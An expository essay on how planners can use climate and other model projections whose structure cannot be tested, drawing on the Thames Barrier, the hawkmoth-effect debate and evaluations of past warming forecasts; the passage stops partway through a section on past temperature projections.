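# Making decisions with model projections whose structure cannot be tested

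## What a projection is and why its model structure may be untestable

A model projection describes what would happen if stated assumptions held. For example, it might estimate how far the sea would rise if greenhouse gas emissions followed a certain path. Governments and companies rely on projections when they have to commit money or make rules long before the results are known. The projected conditions often lie outside anything observed, so nobody can test the model's equations under them before the decision is due. Climate scientists and philosophers of science have argued for decades about what such a model can justify. More recently, developers of advanced AI have faced much the same problem.

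The Thames Barrier, a set of gates across the river in east London, protects the city from North Sea storm tides. The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, expects the barrier to stop giving the required protection around 2070. According to its *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*, the agency will choose by 2040 among seven ways of upgrading or replacing it. A barrier meant to last until 2100 and beyond must be high enough for future sea-level rise, and estimates of that rise differ. University of Southampton's *Thames Estuary report highlights changes over decade* (2021) puts the possible rise in the estuary at up to 1.15 metres by 2100 under the higher UK climate scenario. Eos' *A new way for coastal planners to explore the costs* gives 1.9 metres as the worst case in official UK guidance, and adds that recent evidence makes even worse outcomes plausible. A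 barrier that is too low could let the sea into a city where the present defences protect more than 1.4 million people. The most elaborate designs, with a second set of gates and locks for ships, cost more than the agency can justify on current projections, though it expects to need such a design by 2120 whichever option it chooses.

An AI developer faces a similar choice when it decides how capable a model must be before it needs stronger safeguards, such as better protection against theft. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Google also sets alert thresholds, which should warn that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. To decide how early the alert should come, Google needs some view of how fast ability will grow. Anthropic (2026), another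 developer, describes its policy as an attempt to deal with risks that did not exist when it wrote the policy.

### Projection, prediction and the parts of a model

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, distinguishes predictions from projections. The IPCC's *Glossary* defines a climate prediction as an estimate of what will actually happen, starting from a particular state of the climate, over a period such as a season or a decade. A climate projection is the simulated response to a scenario of future emissions, and the scenario rests on assumptions about society and technology that may never come true. If the world emits less than the scenario assumed, and the sea rises less than projected, the model has not failed, because the assumed emissions did not occur.

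A projection usually also depends on a less visible condition, which is that the model leaves out nothing important. Carbon Brief's *The challenges in projecting future global sea levels* (2026) gives the IPCC's "likely" rise in global sea level by 2100 as 44 to 76 centimetres on a medium path of emissions. That range covers only processes that scientists already understand well, so it depends on other processes being unimportant as well as on the emissions.

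A model can be wrong in its starting conditions, its parameters or its structure. In a model of Antarctic ice, the starting conditions include how thick the ice is today and where the glaciers lift off the seabed and begin to float. The parameters are the numbers in the equations, such as how quickly water of a given temperature melts the ice from below. The structure is the form of the equations and the list of processes they include. One structural question is whether to include marine ice cliff instability, a runaway collapse of tall ice cliffs after the floating ice in front of them has gone. Carbon Brief reports that researchers still disagree on whether this is likely to happen this century.

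*Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of his Apprentices* (Frigg, Bradley and colleagues, 2014) uses the term "structural model error" for a difference between a model's equations and the true equations of the system. It contrasts this with parameter uncertainty, where the equations have the right form but the modeller does not know which parameter values to use. A correct set of values then exists, and better data may narrow the search for it. When the structure is wrong, no set of values will make the model perfect, and it is no longer clear what the modeller would be searching for.

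Modellers explore their uncertainty with ensembles, which are sets of runs that differ in some chosen respect. According to the IPCC, runs of one model from different starting conditions show the climate's own variability, runs with different parameter values show how much those values matter, and runs of several models include differences in model structure. Adding models will not reveal a systematic error that they all share, such as the omission of the same process. For such errors the IPCC points to comparisons with observations "wherever available", but there are no observations yet for the year 2100.

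### What a decision needs from a probability

Suppose 30 of the 100 runs in an ensemble show the sea rising more than a metre by 2100. That 30% describes the runs, and treating it as the chance that the sea will rise that much requires a further claim. Frigg and colleagues call a probability decision-relevant when it is good enough for placing bets, setting insurance premiums or making public policy. Numbers can satisfy every axiom of probability without being good enough for these purposes. A model may also be good enough for one use but not another, an idea philosophers discuss as adequacy for purpose.

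The standard rule for using such probabilities is to choose the option with the highest expected value. For an option $a$ and possible outcomes $o_1, o_2, \dots$, one multiplies the value of each outcome under that option by its probability and adds up the results:

$$EV(a)=\sum_i p_i\,v(a,o_i)$$

Suppose a low sea barrier costs £2 billion and a high one £4 billion. The high barrier always holds, but if the sea overtops the low one, the flood does £20 billion of damage. If the probability of overtopping is $p$, the low barrier has an expected cost of £$(2+20p)$ billion, which equals the cost of the high barrier when $p=0.1$. The low barrier is the better choice at 5%, where its expected cost is £3 billion, but the high barrier is better at 20%, where the low one's expected cost is £6 billion.

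The formula takes $p$ as given, so it treats a figure from an untested model the same as one from a century of tide records. This is why Kopp, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2023), in *Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users*, warn about benefit-cost analysis, the usual way of weighing public works. It derives from a version of the expected-value rule, so it requires well-defined probabilities. The IPCC's latest assessment had four rival distributions for sea level in 2100, which differ in how they project the ice sheets. Two came from projects comparing ice-sheet models, one from modelling that allows ice cliffs to collapse, and one from the structured judgement of experts. If one of them implied a $p$ of 5% and another 20%, the rule would pick a different barrier depending on which the planner used.

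Kopp and colleagues connect this to deep uncertainty, in which analysts do not know the right model or probabilities, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on them. The problem also arises in real decisions. The Environment Agency finds the balance of costs and benefits "very similar" for four of its seven options, so a modest change in the probabilities could plausibly reorder those four.

### Why the structure may escape testing

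The models behind many projections are hard to test before people have to rely on their probabilities, most obviously because the evidence comes too late. Londoners will learn the sea level of 2100 some sixty years after the agency has made its choice. AI developers have the same problem on a much shorter timescale. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to clarify whether its models add to biological risk, and found that such studies take so long that more powerful models exist by the time they finish.

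The range of past conditions also limits how well a model can be tested. Frigg, Smith and Stainforth stress in *An Assessment of the Foundational Assumptions in High-Resolution Climate Projections* that climate projections are extrapolations. These projections depend directly on how well the model represents the interaction of physical processes. If a process played little part in the past, a model without it can match the past just as well as a model with it. We can then learn very little from the match about a future in which that process dominates.

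Projections are also hard to test because there is only one Earth. A weather forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain can look back at hundreds of such days and count how often it rained. But we will observe the sea level in 2100 only once, and the result will be compatible with almost any probability that someone assigned to it beforehand, other than zero or one. AI development also happens only once, so we can't rerun it to see whether the same trend would continue.

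Finally, modellers have often already used the data that could have tested the model. They adjust the parameters until the output fits the observations (calibration, or tuning), so the fit is no longer independent evidence for the equations. They can hold back part of the data, tune on the rest and then compare the output with the part they held back. *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) reports that in practice this comparison usually goes badly and the modellers tune again, which makes the test part of the calibration. The paper calls the result "forced empirical adequacy".

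Their paper is the classic statement of a stronger thesis, that nobody can verify a numerical model of a natural system, in the sense of establishing that it is true. Two earth scientists and a philosopher wrote it with models of groundwater and rock in mind, of the kind that the US government was using to judge a planned nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. They argue that proof is possible only in a closed system, such as formal logic, where every component is fixed and known. A groundwater model requires values for how easily water passes through the rock at every point, but geologists have measurements from only a few places, usually at a much smaller scale than the model's cells. They remark in a note that knowing those values perfectly would require mining out the whole region. Even the measurements depend on assumptions about the instruments and the state of the rock.

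Every comparison with data tests the model together with many auxiliary assumptions. If the comparison fails, the modeller may not be able to tell which assumption is wrong. Oreskes and colleagues think a successful comparison leaves the modeller in a worse position, because more than one model can produce the same output, and two errors can cancel each other unnoticed. Concluding from a good match that the model is true is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. In their example, someone promises to stay at home and work if it rains. A visitor who finds them working at home can't infer that it is raining.

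This argument is logically sound, but it applies to all of empirical science. Oreskes and colleagues acknowledge that no scientific hypothesis of any kind can pass the test. Engineers build bridges using mechanics that nobody has verified in this sense, and nobody considers that a reason to stop. Because every model fails this standard, it cannot help a planner tell a good model from a bad one. Part of the disagreement is about terminology. In *Testing ecological models*, Rykiel (1996) found that some ecologists called validation essential and others called it impossible.

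The practical half of the paper matters more for decisions. A small input error may have little effect over the period of the data but grow large over a much longer one, and the system itself may change. Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five studies in which hydrologists checked a model's predictions against later events. None of the models had predicted accurately, typically because the modellers had misconceived the system or failed to foresee a change in it. Five groundwater studies are limited evidence about climate models, but these were structural failures in models that had already fitted past data, which is the concern with projections. Oreskes and colleagues still hold that models can be confirmed by degrees, and that confirmation strengthens as successful tests become more numerous and varied.

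### Two curves

A small calculation shows how a good fit can hide a structural error. Suppose someone has measured a growing quantity from time 0 to time 4 and needs its value at time 12. One candidate is the exponential curve $E(t)=2^t$, which doubles at every step. Another is a logistic curve, which begins in almost the same way and levels off at a ceiling of 1,000:

$$L(t)=\frac{1000}{1+999\cdot 2^{-t}}$$

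| Time | Exponential | Logistic | Exponential divided by logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 16 | 15.76 | 1.015 |
| 7 | 128 | 113.6 | 1.127 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 804 | 5.1 |

At time 4 the curves differ by about 1.5%, so measurements accurate to 5% cannot distinguish them. At time 12 the curves differ by a factor of five.

Now suppose the analyst believes in the exponential. She keeps the starting value at 1 and allows every growth rate that passes within 5% of the measurement at time 4. That error compounds to roughly 15% by time 12, so she reports a range of about 3,500 to 4,700. This range correctly states the parameter uncertainty. But if the logistic curve is the true one, the value at time 12 is 804, and even the bottom of her range is more than four times that. No choice of growth rate would have helped, since an exponential never levels off. The ceiling is also uncertain,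 because any ceiling above 300 passes the same 5% test, and a ceiling of 300 would put the value at time 12 near 280.

The analyst's difficulty would largely disappear if she could wait. By time 7 the gap between the curves is nearly 13%, well outside the measurement error, so her model can be tested, but not by time 4. Projections of sea level in 2100 are similar. Tide gauges will eventually measure the outcome, which gives a planner a reason to postpone decisions that can safely wait. The Thames plan does this to some extent. The Environment Agency checks its indicators every five years and revises the plan every ten, according to the agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*. But waiting has limits. The agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* records that the deadline for choosing the barrier has been brought forward from 2050 to 2040.

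Other claims can never be tested. Nobody will observe the sea level that would have followed from an emissions path the world did not take, and a single outcome cannot show that 30% was the right probability to assign to it.

More often, part of a model can be tested. The expansion of sea water as it warms is comparatively simple physics. The idea that floating ice shelves hold back the glaciers behind them was tested directly in 2002, when the Larsen B shelf in Antarctica collapsed and the glaciers sped up. Scientists still dispute whether exposed ice cliffs would then collapse in a runaway sequence. How much the untested part matters depends on the decision. Kopp and colleagues note that sea-level projections diverge less over the next few decades than later in the century, and less at lower emissions than at higher ones. The dispute about ice cliffs therefore matters much less for a river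 wall that has to last until 2050 than for a barrier that has to last until 2100.

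## Whether a small structural error can ruin a probability forecast

The analyst who trusted the exponential curve failed because her equation was far from the truth by the date that mattered. In their 2014 paper on Laplace's Demon, Frigg and colleagues argue that even a model with almost correct equations can give badly wrong probabilities if it is nonlinear, meaning that effects are not proportional to their causes. Climate models are nonlinear, so if the argument holds in general, even an excellent climate model could give worthless probabilities for 2100. Other philosophers think the argument proves much less, and the two sides have exchanged papers on it for years.

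### Why chaos alone leaves probabilities intact

The example in the 2014 paper is a pond of fast-breeding fish. Let $x$ be the number of fish as a share of the most the pond can hold, so that $x$ lies between 0 and 1. Each week the population changes by the rule

$$x_{t+1}=4x_t(1-x_t)$$

When there are few fish, they nearly quadruple in a week, and when the pond is almost full, the population crashes. Mathematicians call this rule the logistic map. It behaves very differently from the smooth logistic curve of the previous section.

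If the pond starts at 0.300, the rule gives 0.043 after ten weeks, which is nearly empty. If it starts at 0.301, the rule gives 0.620. The reason becomes visible if we write $x$ as $\sin^2\theta$, because each week then simply doubles the angle:

$$4\sin^2\theta\,(1-\sin^2\theta)=\sin^2 2\theta$$

Any error in the angle also doubles each week, so after ten weeks it is 1,024 times as large. This is sensitive dependence on initial conditions, or the butterfly effect. Nobody can count fish accurately enough to forecast the population far ahead, even with a perfect equation.

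A forecaster with a perfect equation can still give good probabilities. She assigns a probability to each starting value consistent with her count, then runs them all through the equation. If the starting values that carry 30% of the probability end up between 0.6 and 0.7, there is a 30% chance of finding the population there. Her forecast becomes vaguer as the weeks pass, until it shows only how often the pond's population is at each level in the long run, but it does not mislead her, because the equation introduces no error. Frigg and colleagues stress this difference because a user learns little from a vague forecast but will lose money by betting on a misleading one.

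### The demon's two apprentices

In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew the laws of nature and the exact state of the world, and could compute the whole future from them. Frigg and colleagues give this Demon two apprentices, both with unlimited computing power. The Senior Apprentice knows the true law of the pond but can count the fish only roughly, so she is in the position just described. The Freshman counts as roughly as she does, and his law is also slightly wrong. He uses the logistic map, while the fish actually follow

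$$x_{t+1}=4x_t(1-x_t)\left[(1-e)+\tfrac{4}{5}\,e\,(1+x_t-x_t^2)\right]$$

with $e=0.1$. If $F$ is the Freshman's figure for next week, the true figure works out as $F-0.02F(1-F)$. The gap between them is widest when $F$ is one half, where it is 0.005, or half a percent of what the pond can hold. On a graph the two laws are hard to tell apart.

The Freshman therefore relies on what the paper calls the closeness-to-goodness link, which holds that a model close enough to the truth will give predictions close enough to be useful. For a single starting value, this soon fails, even if he counts the fish exactly. Starting from 0.300, his law gives 0.022 after four weeks and the true law gives 0.025, but after ten weeks his gives 0.043 and the true one gives 0.347.

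To test the Freshman's probabilities, Frigg and colleagues divided the range from 0 to 1 into 32 bins and picked a true starting value at random. According to the accepted manuscript, they then drew another 1,023 points around it from a bell curve. They ran all 1,024 points through both laws and counted how many landed in each bin. After two and four weeks the counts from the two laws overlapped fairly well. After eight weeks they hardly overlapped, and the Freshman was giving high probabilities to events that did not happen and very low ones to events that did. Frigg and colleagues call this the hawkmoth effect. Erica Thompson coined the name in her 2013 doctoral thesis, mainly to pair the butterfly of the butterfly effect with a lesser-known relative, though she also noted that the hawkmoth is suitably camouflaged.

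One bad result could be bad luck, so the authors repeated the calculation for 2,048 random starting distributions. They measured the mismatch by relative entropy, which compares the Freshman's probability $p^F_i$ for each bin with the true one $p^T_i$:

$$S=\sum_i p^F_i\,\ln\frac{p^F_i}{p^T_i}$$

The score is zero when the two distributions agree in every bin, and in this set-up it could reach about 10.4. The disjoint pair scored 8.23. After eight weeks, the Freshman's probabilities were close to the true ones in only about a quarter of the cases, and almost half of the cases scored 7 or more. He cannot tell the good cases from the bad without knowing the true law.

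The weekly doubling of errors explains the timing. An error of 0.005 in the first week grows to 0.04 by the fourth and 0.64 by the eighth, which is most of the range. But doubling also spreads out the starting points, by a factor of roughly 256 over eight weeks. Two forecasts can be disjoint by then only if neither has spread over the whole range, so the starting points must have lain in a band well under 0.01 wide. With a less precise count of the fish, both forecasts would have been vague by week eight and would have overlapped. The forecasts can therefore be disjoint only if the forecaster's measurement error is about as small as the error in his equation, or smaller.

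Frigg and colleagues also report that after 16 and 32 weeks the two distributions look similar again, and that both resemble the long-run pattern of the logistic map. This matters because climate projections usually concern long-run statistics, not the state of the atmosphere on a given day. Frigg and colleagues answer that two similar laws need not have similar long-run patterns, and that a climate under changing conditions has no fixed long-run pattern. Both points are fair, but in the one system they simulated, the misleading phase was temporary.

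### Betting on slightly wrong probabilities

The Freshman might decide to forecast only four weeks ahead, where his probabilities look nearly right. Frigg and colleagues test this by letting him open a casino that takes bets on which bin the fish population will be in after four weeks. He sets odds he considers fair, so a winning bet pays the stake divided by his probability for that bin. If he gives a bin one chance in 100, a winning £1 bet pays £100. If the true chance is one in 20, each £1 bet on that bin returns £5 on average.

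Nine gamblers each started with £1,000. In every round, the first bet a tenth of his wealth on outcomes to which the casino gave a probability above 1/2, the second bet a tenth of his on those between 1/4 and 1/2, and so on down to the ninth, who bet on those below 1/256. None of them knew anything about fish that the casino did not. After 2,500 rounds, seven of the nine had at least ten times what they started with, and the other two had gone bankrupt. In a further test, 2,048 casinos each had £1 million in capital and a different starting distribution. Most failed within a few rounds, and the last failed after 40.

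Two distributions can look alike on a chart but differ by a large factor in the bins where both are low, which carry the longest odds. This is the most useful part of the thought experiment for anyone who sets premiums or designs sea defences, because planning for a rare flood depends on those bins. The casino is an extreme case, though, because it accepts every bet at the model's own odds and keeps no margin.

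Frigg and colleagues tentatively suggest that the Freshman set a floor and never treat any outcome as less likely than that, whatever his model implies. With a floor of 0.05, two of the seven winning gamblers still make money. One does with a floor of 0.1, and none with a floor of 0.2. The resulting numbers are no longer probabilities, because they can add up to more than 1. With a floor of 0.2, for example, an outcome that the model makes 95% likely keeps its 0.95, but its failure to occur gets 0.2, for a total of 1.15. The expected-value formula doesn't work with such numbers, and Frigg and colleagues leave open which decision rule should replace it.

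A more orthodox response is to use several models instead of one. The Freshman could assign a probability to each law that might govern the pond, make a forecast with each, and average the results. Frigg and colleagues object that nobody can say what the set of all possible laws contains, or how to assign probabilities across it without being arbitrary. In practice he would average over the laws he had thought of, and the true one may not be among them. The ensembles discussed earlier, whose models share the same omission, have this problem in practice.

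### Structural stability

All of this concerns one equation, so a critic can reply that the Freshman's pond is an unusual case. To generalise the result, Frigg and colleagues use the notion of structural stability from dynamical systems theory, a branch of mathematics. Roughly, a system is structurally stable if a small change to its equation changes its behaviour only a little.

Lam (2021), in *Climate modelling and structural stability*, gives a precise version. Let $f$ be the rule that takes the system from one state to the next. The rule is structurally stable if every rule $g$ that is close enough to $f$ satisfies

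$$f=h^{-1}\circ g\circ h$$

for some $h$ that relabels the states continuously and reversibly. One can picture the paths of the system drawn on a rubber sheet. If the rule is stable, stretching the sheet without tearing it will turn the paths of $f$ into those of any close neighbour. The two then have the same resting points and cycles, although not necessarily in the same places.

A frictionless pendulum fails this test. It swings forever, but with the slightest friction it eventually stops, and stretching cannot turn an endless cycle into a path that comes to rest.

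Mathematicians at first hoped that stable systems were the normal case. In 1962 Mauricio Peixoto showed that this is true for continuous motion on a two-dimensional surface, in the sense that every system has stable ones arbitrarily close to it. In 1966 Stephen Smale showed that in higher dimensions some systems have no stable system nearby. Climate models have an enormous number of dimensions. Frigg and colleagues conclude that we should presume a nonlinear model to be unstable, so anyone who wants to use it for prediction must argue that it is stable. They admit that this "is not an easy task". They thought their conclusion threatened work including UKCP09, a set of official local climate projections for the United Kingdom.

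The argument assumes that if the true law is unstable, the probabilities from a slightly wrong model will drift away from the true ones. Its authors expect this to hold, but they describe it as a plausibility assumption and acknowledge that they know of no rigorous proof.

### The reply from Winsberg and his co-authors

The philosopher Eric Winsberg and several co-authors have attacked this reasoning. Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2018) give the most mathematical version of the argument in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths*. Their main point is that a system can lack structural stability even if nearly all the models close to it are excellent. Stability requires *every* sufficiently close model to behave in qualitatively the same way. A system therefore lacks it if, however close one looks, even one model behaves differently.

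The definition also doesn't specify the size of an error or how fast it grows, whereas in a chaotic system almost any small error in the starting state grows at a rate one can calculate. A model of the pendulum without friction is wrong about its eventual fate, but it may be almost perfect for the next few swings. Nabergall and colleagues use the solar system as their example. They argue that its dynamics are structurally unstable, yet astronomers predict the planets' motions extremely well.

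They also deny that Smale's theorem shows instability to be normal. The theorem is about which systems lie near which others, not how common they are. For example, there is a fraction between any two numbers on the number line, yet a number picked at random has zero probability of being a fraction. Smale proved that not every system has a stable one arbitrarily close to it, which does not imply that most systems, or most climate models, are unstable.

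The pond is a poor illustration of the theorem. The standard definition that Nabergall and colleagues use covers only rules under which each state has exactly one predecessor. In the logistic map, 0.3 and 0.7 both lead to 0.84, so this week's population doesn't determine last week's. If we stretch the definition to include such rules, even a rule that always returns the same number counts as unstable. Nabergall and colleagues note that one looser definition does apply to the logistic map, but under it the map is stable for many values of its growth parameter. This objection seems to me the most damaging, because it breaks the link between the simulation and the mathematics that was supposed to generalise it.

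Nabergall and colleagues then question whether the Freshman's law was close to the truth. The 2014 paper measures closeness by the largest error after one step, and they prove two theorems about how easily a model can pass that test. The first is that, for any two rules whose outputs stay within bounds, mixing a small enough amount of one into the other keeps the one-step error below any chosen limit. Rules that describe quite different physics therefore count as close, so it is unsurprising that some soon diverge from the original and others never do.

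The second theorem of Nabergall and colleagues is about polynomials, which are sums of powers of $x$, each multiplied by a coefficient. The Freshman's law is one example. However small a bound one chooses, infinitely many polynomials stay within it for $x$ between 0 and 1, even though all their coefficients are sizeable. For example, $x^{20}-x^{21}$ never exceeds about 0.018 in that range, but at $x=2$ it is below minus one million. A large change to an equation can therefore look tiny over the range where the two versions are compared. Nabergall and colleagues think the extra term in the fish law is a change of this kind. They make an algebra error, which affects neither theorem, and so place the widest gap between the two laws at $x=0.5$. The laws agree exactly there, and the gap is widest near 0.15 and 0.85.

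The theorems weaken the claim that the fish example is typical, since nobody has shown that the errors in real models resemble that extra term. But they also support the earlier point that many different laws can fit the same limited data, so the modeller needs a reason beyond the fit, such as knowledge of the physics, to think that the true law is close to the model's and differs from it in a way that would not ruin the forecast.

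### How much of the argument survives

In *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, Frigg and Smith (2022) reject the criticisms and maintain that structural error sets limits in principle on probability forecasts from models whose dynamics are structurally unstable. The 2014 paper opened with a broader claim, that the slightest structural error compromises the decision-relevant predictions of a nonlinear model. The narrower claim is easier to defend, but a planner still has to find out whether it applies to the model being used. It also doesn't establish how large the forecast errors will be, because an unstable model may predict well over the whole period a planner needs.

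Part of the dispute is about whether structural error can behave like chaos at all. The philosopher Conor Mayo-Wilson proposed making the comparison exact with a property he called structural mixing. A model has this property if, for any neighbourhood of similar models, however small, and any target region, some model in the neighbourhood will eventually carry a given starting state into that region. Nabergall and colleagues accept this as a reasonable candidate, but note that a lack of structural stability does not imply it. They add that people who talk about the butterfly effect do not usually have mixing in mind. Chaos is so damaging to forecasts because errors grow quickly, and Nabergall and colleagues find no structural counterpart to that rapid growth.

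Lam thinks the comparison matters less than both sides suppose. A difference in structure can spoil a projection without growing the way chaotic errors do. For example, the two curves in the previous section ended up a factor of five apart, though neither is chaotic. If the model and the real climate settle into qualitatively different patterns, a planner has a problem whether or not anyone can calculate a rate of divergence.

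Winsberg's side accepts that structural errors can be serious, and Nabergall and colleagues give several examples. Seven to ten days before Hurricane Sandy reached the United States in 2012, the European weather centre's ensemble correctly forecast a landfall near New York, while the American ensemble forecast that the storm would head out to sea. The difference between the two models mattered more than uncertainty about the starting conditions. Similarly, models without the chemical reactions that take place on polar clouds would never have produced the hole in the ozone layer, whatever starting conditions the modellers tried. Nabergall and colleagues also report that meteorologists regard structural error as the main source of growing error in weather forecasts.

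Nabergall and colleagues deny that a theorem or the fishpond example can show how often a small structural error ruins a probability forecast. They report that climate modellers find most small changes to a model leave its long-run statistics much as they were. They want the evidence examined case by case, and they object to placing a burden of proof on every modeller because of an example built to go wrong. They also worry about how sweeping doubts about climate science could affect policy. Frigg and colleagues say explicitly that their argument casts no doubt on the reality of human-caused warming, and that imperfect models can still give insight into how a system works.

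Requiring modellers to establish structural stability before using a climate model for prediction looks too strict. Lam observes that most models would probably fail this requirement. Smale's theorem is also compatible with whole classes of climate models being stable. Lam proposes asking instead whether a particular projection is stable enough for its purpose. A modeller might change the equations in ways that the physics allows and see whether the result that matters to the decision changes much. This requirement is weaker than structural stability, and a model can meet it for one quantity but not another. For example, the changes might barely affect the projected global average temperature but completely alter the forecast for a single valley.

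The case-by-case approach has its own weakness when the outcome lies far in the future. Forecasters learned within days which model had been right about Sandy, but they cannot yet check any model against the climate of 2100, so the lack of an observed failure there is poor evidence that a model will succeed. Lam notes that how long a lack of stability takes to show up in real projections is largely unknown. Work by Ed Hawkins and Rowan Sutton on surface temperature averaged over a decade provides some indirect evidence. They found that differences between models tend to outweigh the climate's natural variability as the forecast reaches further ahead.

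Varying the equations also reveals only the sensitivities the modeller thinks to look for. In practice, Nabergall and colleagues worry most about errors that are known and fairly large, such as poorly represented processes and mountains and coasts modelled at low resolution. Omitting the disputed collapse of Antarctic ice cliffs may be another such error, because the model could then lack an entire process. A planner at the Thames Barrier would have reason to worry about that even if every climate model were structurally stable.

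## What past performance shows about a model used under new conditions

A planner cannot prove mathematically that a particular climate model is good enough, so the case for trusting it has to come from evidence, most of it about the past. Scientists have published projections of global warming since 1970, and we can now compare the early ones with what happened.

### What a good fit confirms

Parker (2009) argued in *Confirmation and Adequacy-for-Purpose in Climate Modelling* that when a model reproduces the warming of the past century, the good fit can confirm only the hypothesis that the model is adequate for a particular purpose. Parker was replying to the philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd, who in 2009 defended a version of the view that such a fit confirms the model itself.

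The philosopher Wendy Parker points out in *Model Evaluation* (2020) that modellers usually know from the outset that their model is false, because it simplifies some processes and invents others. It makes little sense to gather evidence that a model is true when everyone already knows it is false. In practice, people who believe that the data have confirmed "the model" may trust all its results, including those distorted by its simplifications.

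Parker distinguishes success on one occasion, which may be luck, from reliability in a type of use. In her example, forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center use a model to predict whether a storm surge will exceed hazardous levels at certain places within 48 hours. The type of use includes the forecasters, how they work and the circumstances, including a climate like today's. Years of correct forecasts support the claim that the model is adequate for that use, but they do not directly support using it for surges in 2100, when the circumstances will be different.

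A model used under new conditions is harder to evaluate than one whose accuracy can be checked directly. An engineer can test a model of a wind farm's output by comparing a sample of its forecasts with the power produced. Nobody can do this for climate projections under several emissions paths, since at most one of the paths will happen. The evaluator has to rely on indirect tests, and it is often unclear how much they show. Parker's example is a model of how radioactive material would spread from a nuclear reactor. Scientists can test it on other materials released elsewhere, but if those places are flat and the reactor stands in complicated terrain, success there is only weak evidence that the model will work at the reactor.

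It may also be unclear what a good model's results should look like. A model can predict temperature well because all its errors are small, or because large errors reliably offset each other. In the second case, a large error in one component does not count against the model's adequacy. The evaluator therefore needs a hypothesis about how the model succeeds before she can tell which errors matter. Sometimes the model's construction is enough to settle whether it is adequate, without any data. For example, a model whose ocean has no currents is useless for studying how currents will change.

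Parker describes how Haasnoot and colleagues evaluated a model built to compare water policies for the Rhine delta up to 2100. They checked whether it put past lake levels on the correct side of the thresholds at which serious damage begins, and whether altering the dikes in the model reduced flood damage by amounts that experts and stakeholders found plausible. They concluded that the model was fit for its purpose because it had passed every check on their list. Parker observes that they never explained why passing those checks was enough.

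### The steps from fit to adequacy

Modellers mostly measure how well a model matches observations (empirical accuracy) and how well it agrees with other models (robustness). In *Building confidence in climate model projections*, Baumberger, Knutti and Hirsch Hadorn (2017) argue that these measurements alone provide little evidence about whether the model is adequate for projecting the future climate. They add a third consideration, support from background knowledge such as physics. In their view, even all three together do not guarantee adequacy, but each gives a reason for confidence that further information can strengthen.

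To get from "the model fits past data" to "the model is adequate for this projection", one needs roughly these premises:

1. The modellers did not produce the fit by adjusting the model to the same data.
2. The model fits because it represents the important processes well enough, and not because its errors happened to cancel.
3. The same processes will control the outcome under the new conditions, and nothing important is missing.

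A model's fit to past data is weaker evidence of its skill if the model was tuned to those data. Holding back some data for testing helps only if the modellers don't use it for tuning. Knutti, Furrer and colleagues (2009), who studied how to combine projections from many models, report a concern that scientists use the same datasets to develop models, evaluate them and decide how much weight each should get. A model that earns a high weight this way may simply have been tuned most thoroughly.

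The philosopher Joel Katzav has argued for judging climate models by severe tests, an idea from Karl Popper that Deborah Mayo later developed into a theory of statistical evidence. Roughly, a hypothesis passes a severe test if it agrees with the data and would probably have failed if it were false. A close fit to the data used to tune a model is not a severe test, because the modellers would have kept adjusting a bad model until it fitted too. In Parker's terms, the hypothesis under test should be that the model is adequate for the purpose.

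By this standard, a test can be severe for one claim and useless for another. In the earlier example of the two curves, measurements up to time 4 could have exposed a badly wrong growth rate, but not a coming ceiling. Severity is also hard to estimate for a climate model because it depends on how often inadequate models would pass, and nobody has a list of the ways a model could be inadequate.

The second premise may not hold when a model's errors cancel. Simpson, Shaw and colleagues (2025) give an Arctic example in *Confronting Earth System Model trends with observations*. One generation of models appeared to reproduce the observed loss of sea ice, but only the runs with too much global warming lost enough ice. A planner who looked only at the ice would have thought those runs were the best.

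Agreement between models offers limited assurance because comparing them cannot reveal an error they all share. Researchers sometimes check a method of combining models with a "perfect model test", in which they treat one model's output as the real climate and try to predict it from the others. According to *Towards reliable projections of global mean surface temperature* (2021), some methods of weighting models pass this test. Critics object that every model differs fundamentally from the real climate and that all models share some limitations. A method can therefore predict another model's output very well and still miss something that all the models leave out.

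Physical understanding bears mainly on the third premise. Energy will still be conserved in 2100, and carbon dioxide will still absorb infrared radiation. This is a reason to expect a model built on these facts to work outside past conditions, and it doesn't apply to a curve fitted to old temperatures. Baldissera Pacchetti, Jebeile and Thompson (2024), in *For a Pluralism of Climate Modelling Strategies*, make a similar point about models that learn the climate's behaviour from data. Such models already forecast the weather about as well as conventional ones. If physics is the reason to trust a conventional model in a changed climate, the developers of a learned model need another reason to expect its patterns to hold.

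Physics doesn't cover everything in a conventional model, though. Clouds are smaller than the model's grid cells, so modellers represent them with simplified formulas whose parameters they tune. Baldissera Pacchetti and colleagues note that the warning about past performance therefore applies to physical models too. Scientists also cannot use background knowledge to justify how a model represents a process they do not yet understand, such as the collapse of ice cliffs.

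### Forecasts of global temperature since 1970

The best evidence comes from projections that scientists published before the outcome was known, because nobody could have tuned them to it. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compares 17 such projections, dating from 1970 to 2001, with observed warming. Fourteen came from a search for early papers that projected both global temperature and carbon dioxide, which found 11 papers. The other three came from the first three IPCC reports, one from each. Each comparison runs from the projection's publication until 2017, or until the projection ended if that was earlier.

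A projection counted as consistent with the observations if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the projected and observed warming rates included zero. Ten of the 17 projections met this test. Of the other seven, four projected too much warming and three too little.

A projection can fail this comparison because the climate model was wrong or because emissions did not follow the assumed path. To separate these, Hausfather and colleagues used radiative forcing, which measures in watts per square metre how much greenhouse gases and other influences alter the planet's energy balance. They divided the warming $\Delta T$ by the change in human-caused forcing $\Delta F$, then multiplied by the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide:

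$$\text{implied response}=3.7\times\frac{\Delta T}{\Delta F}$$

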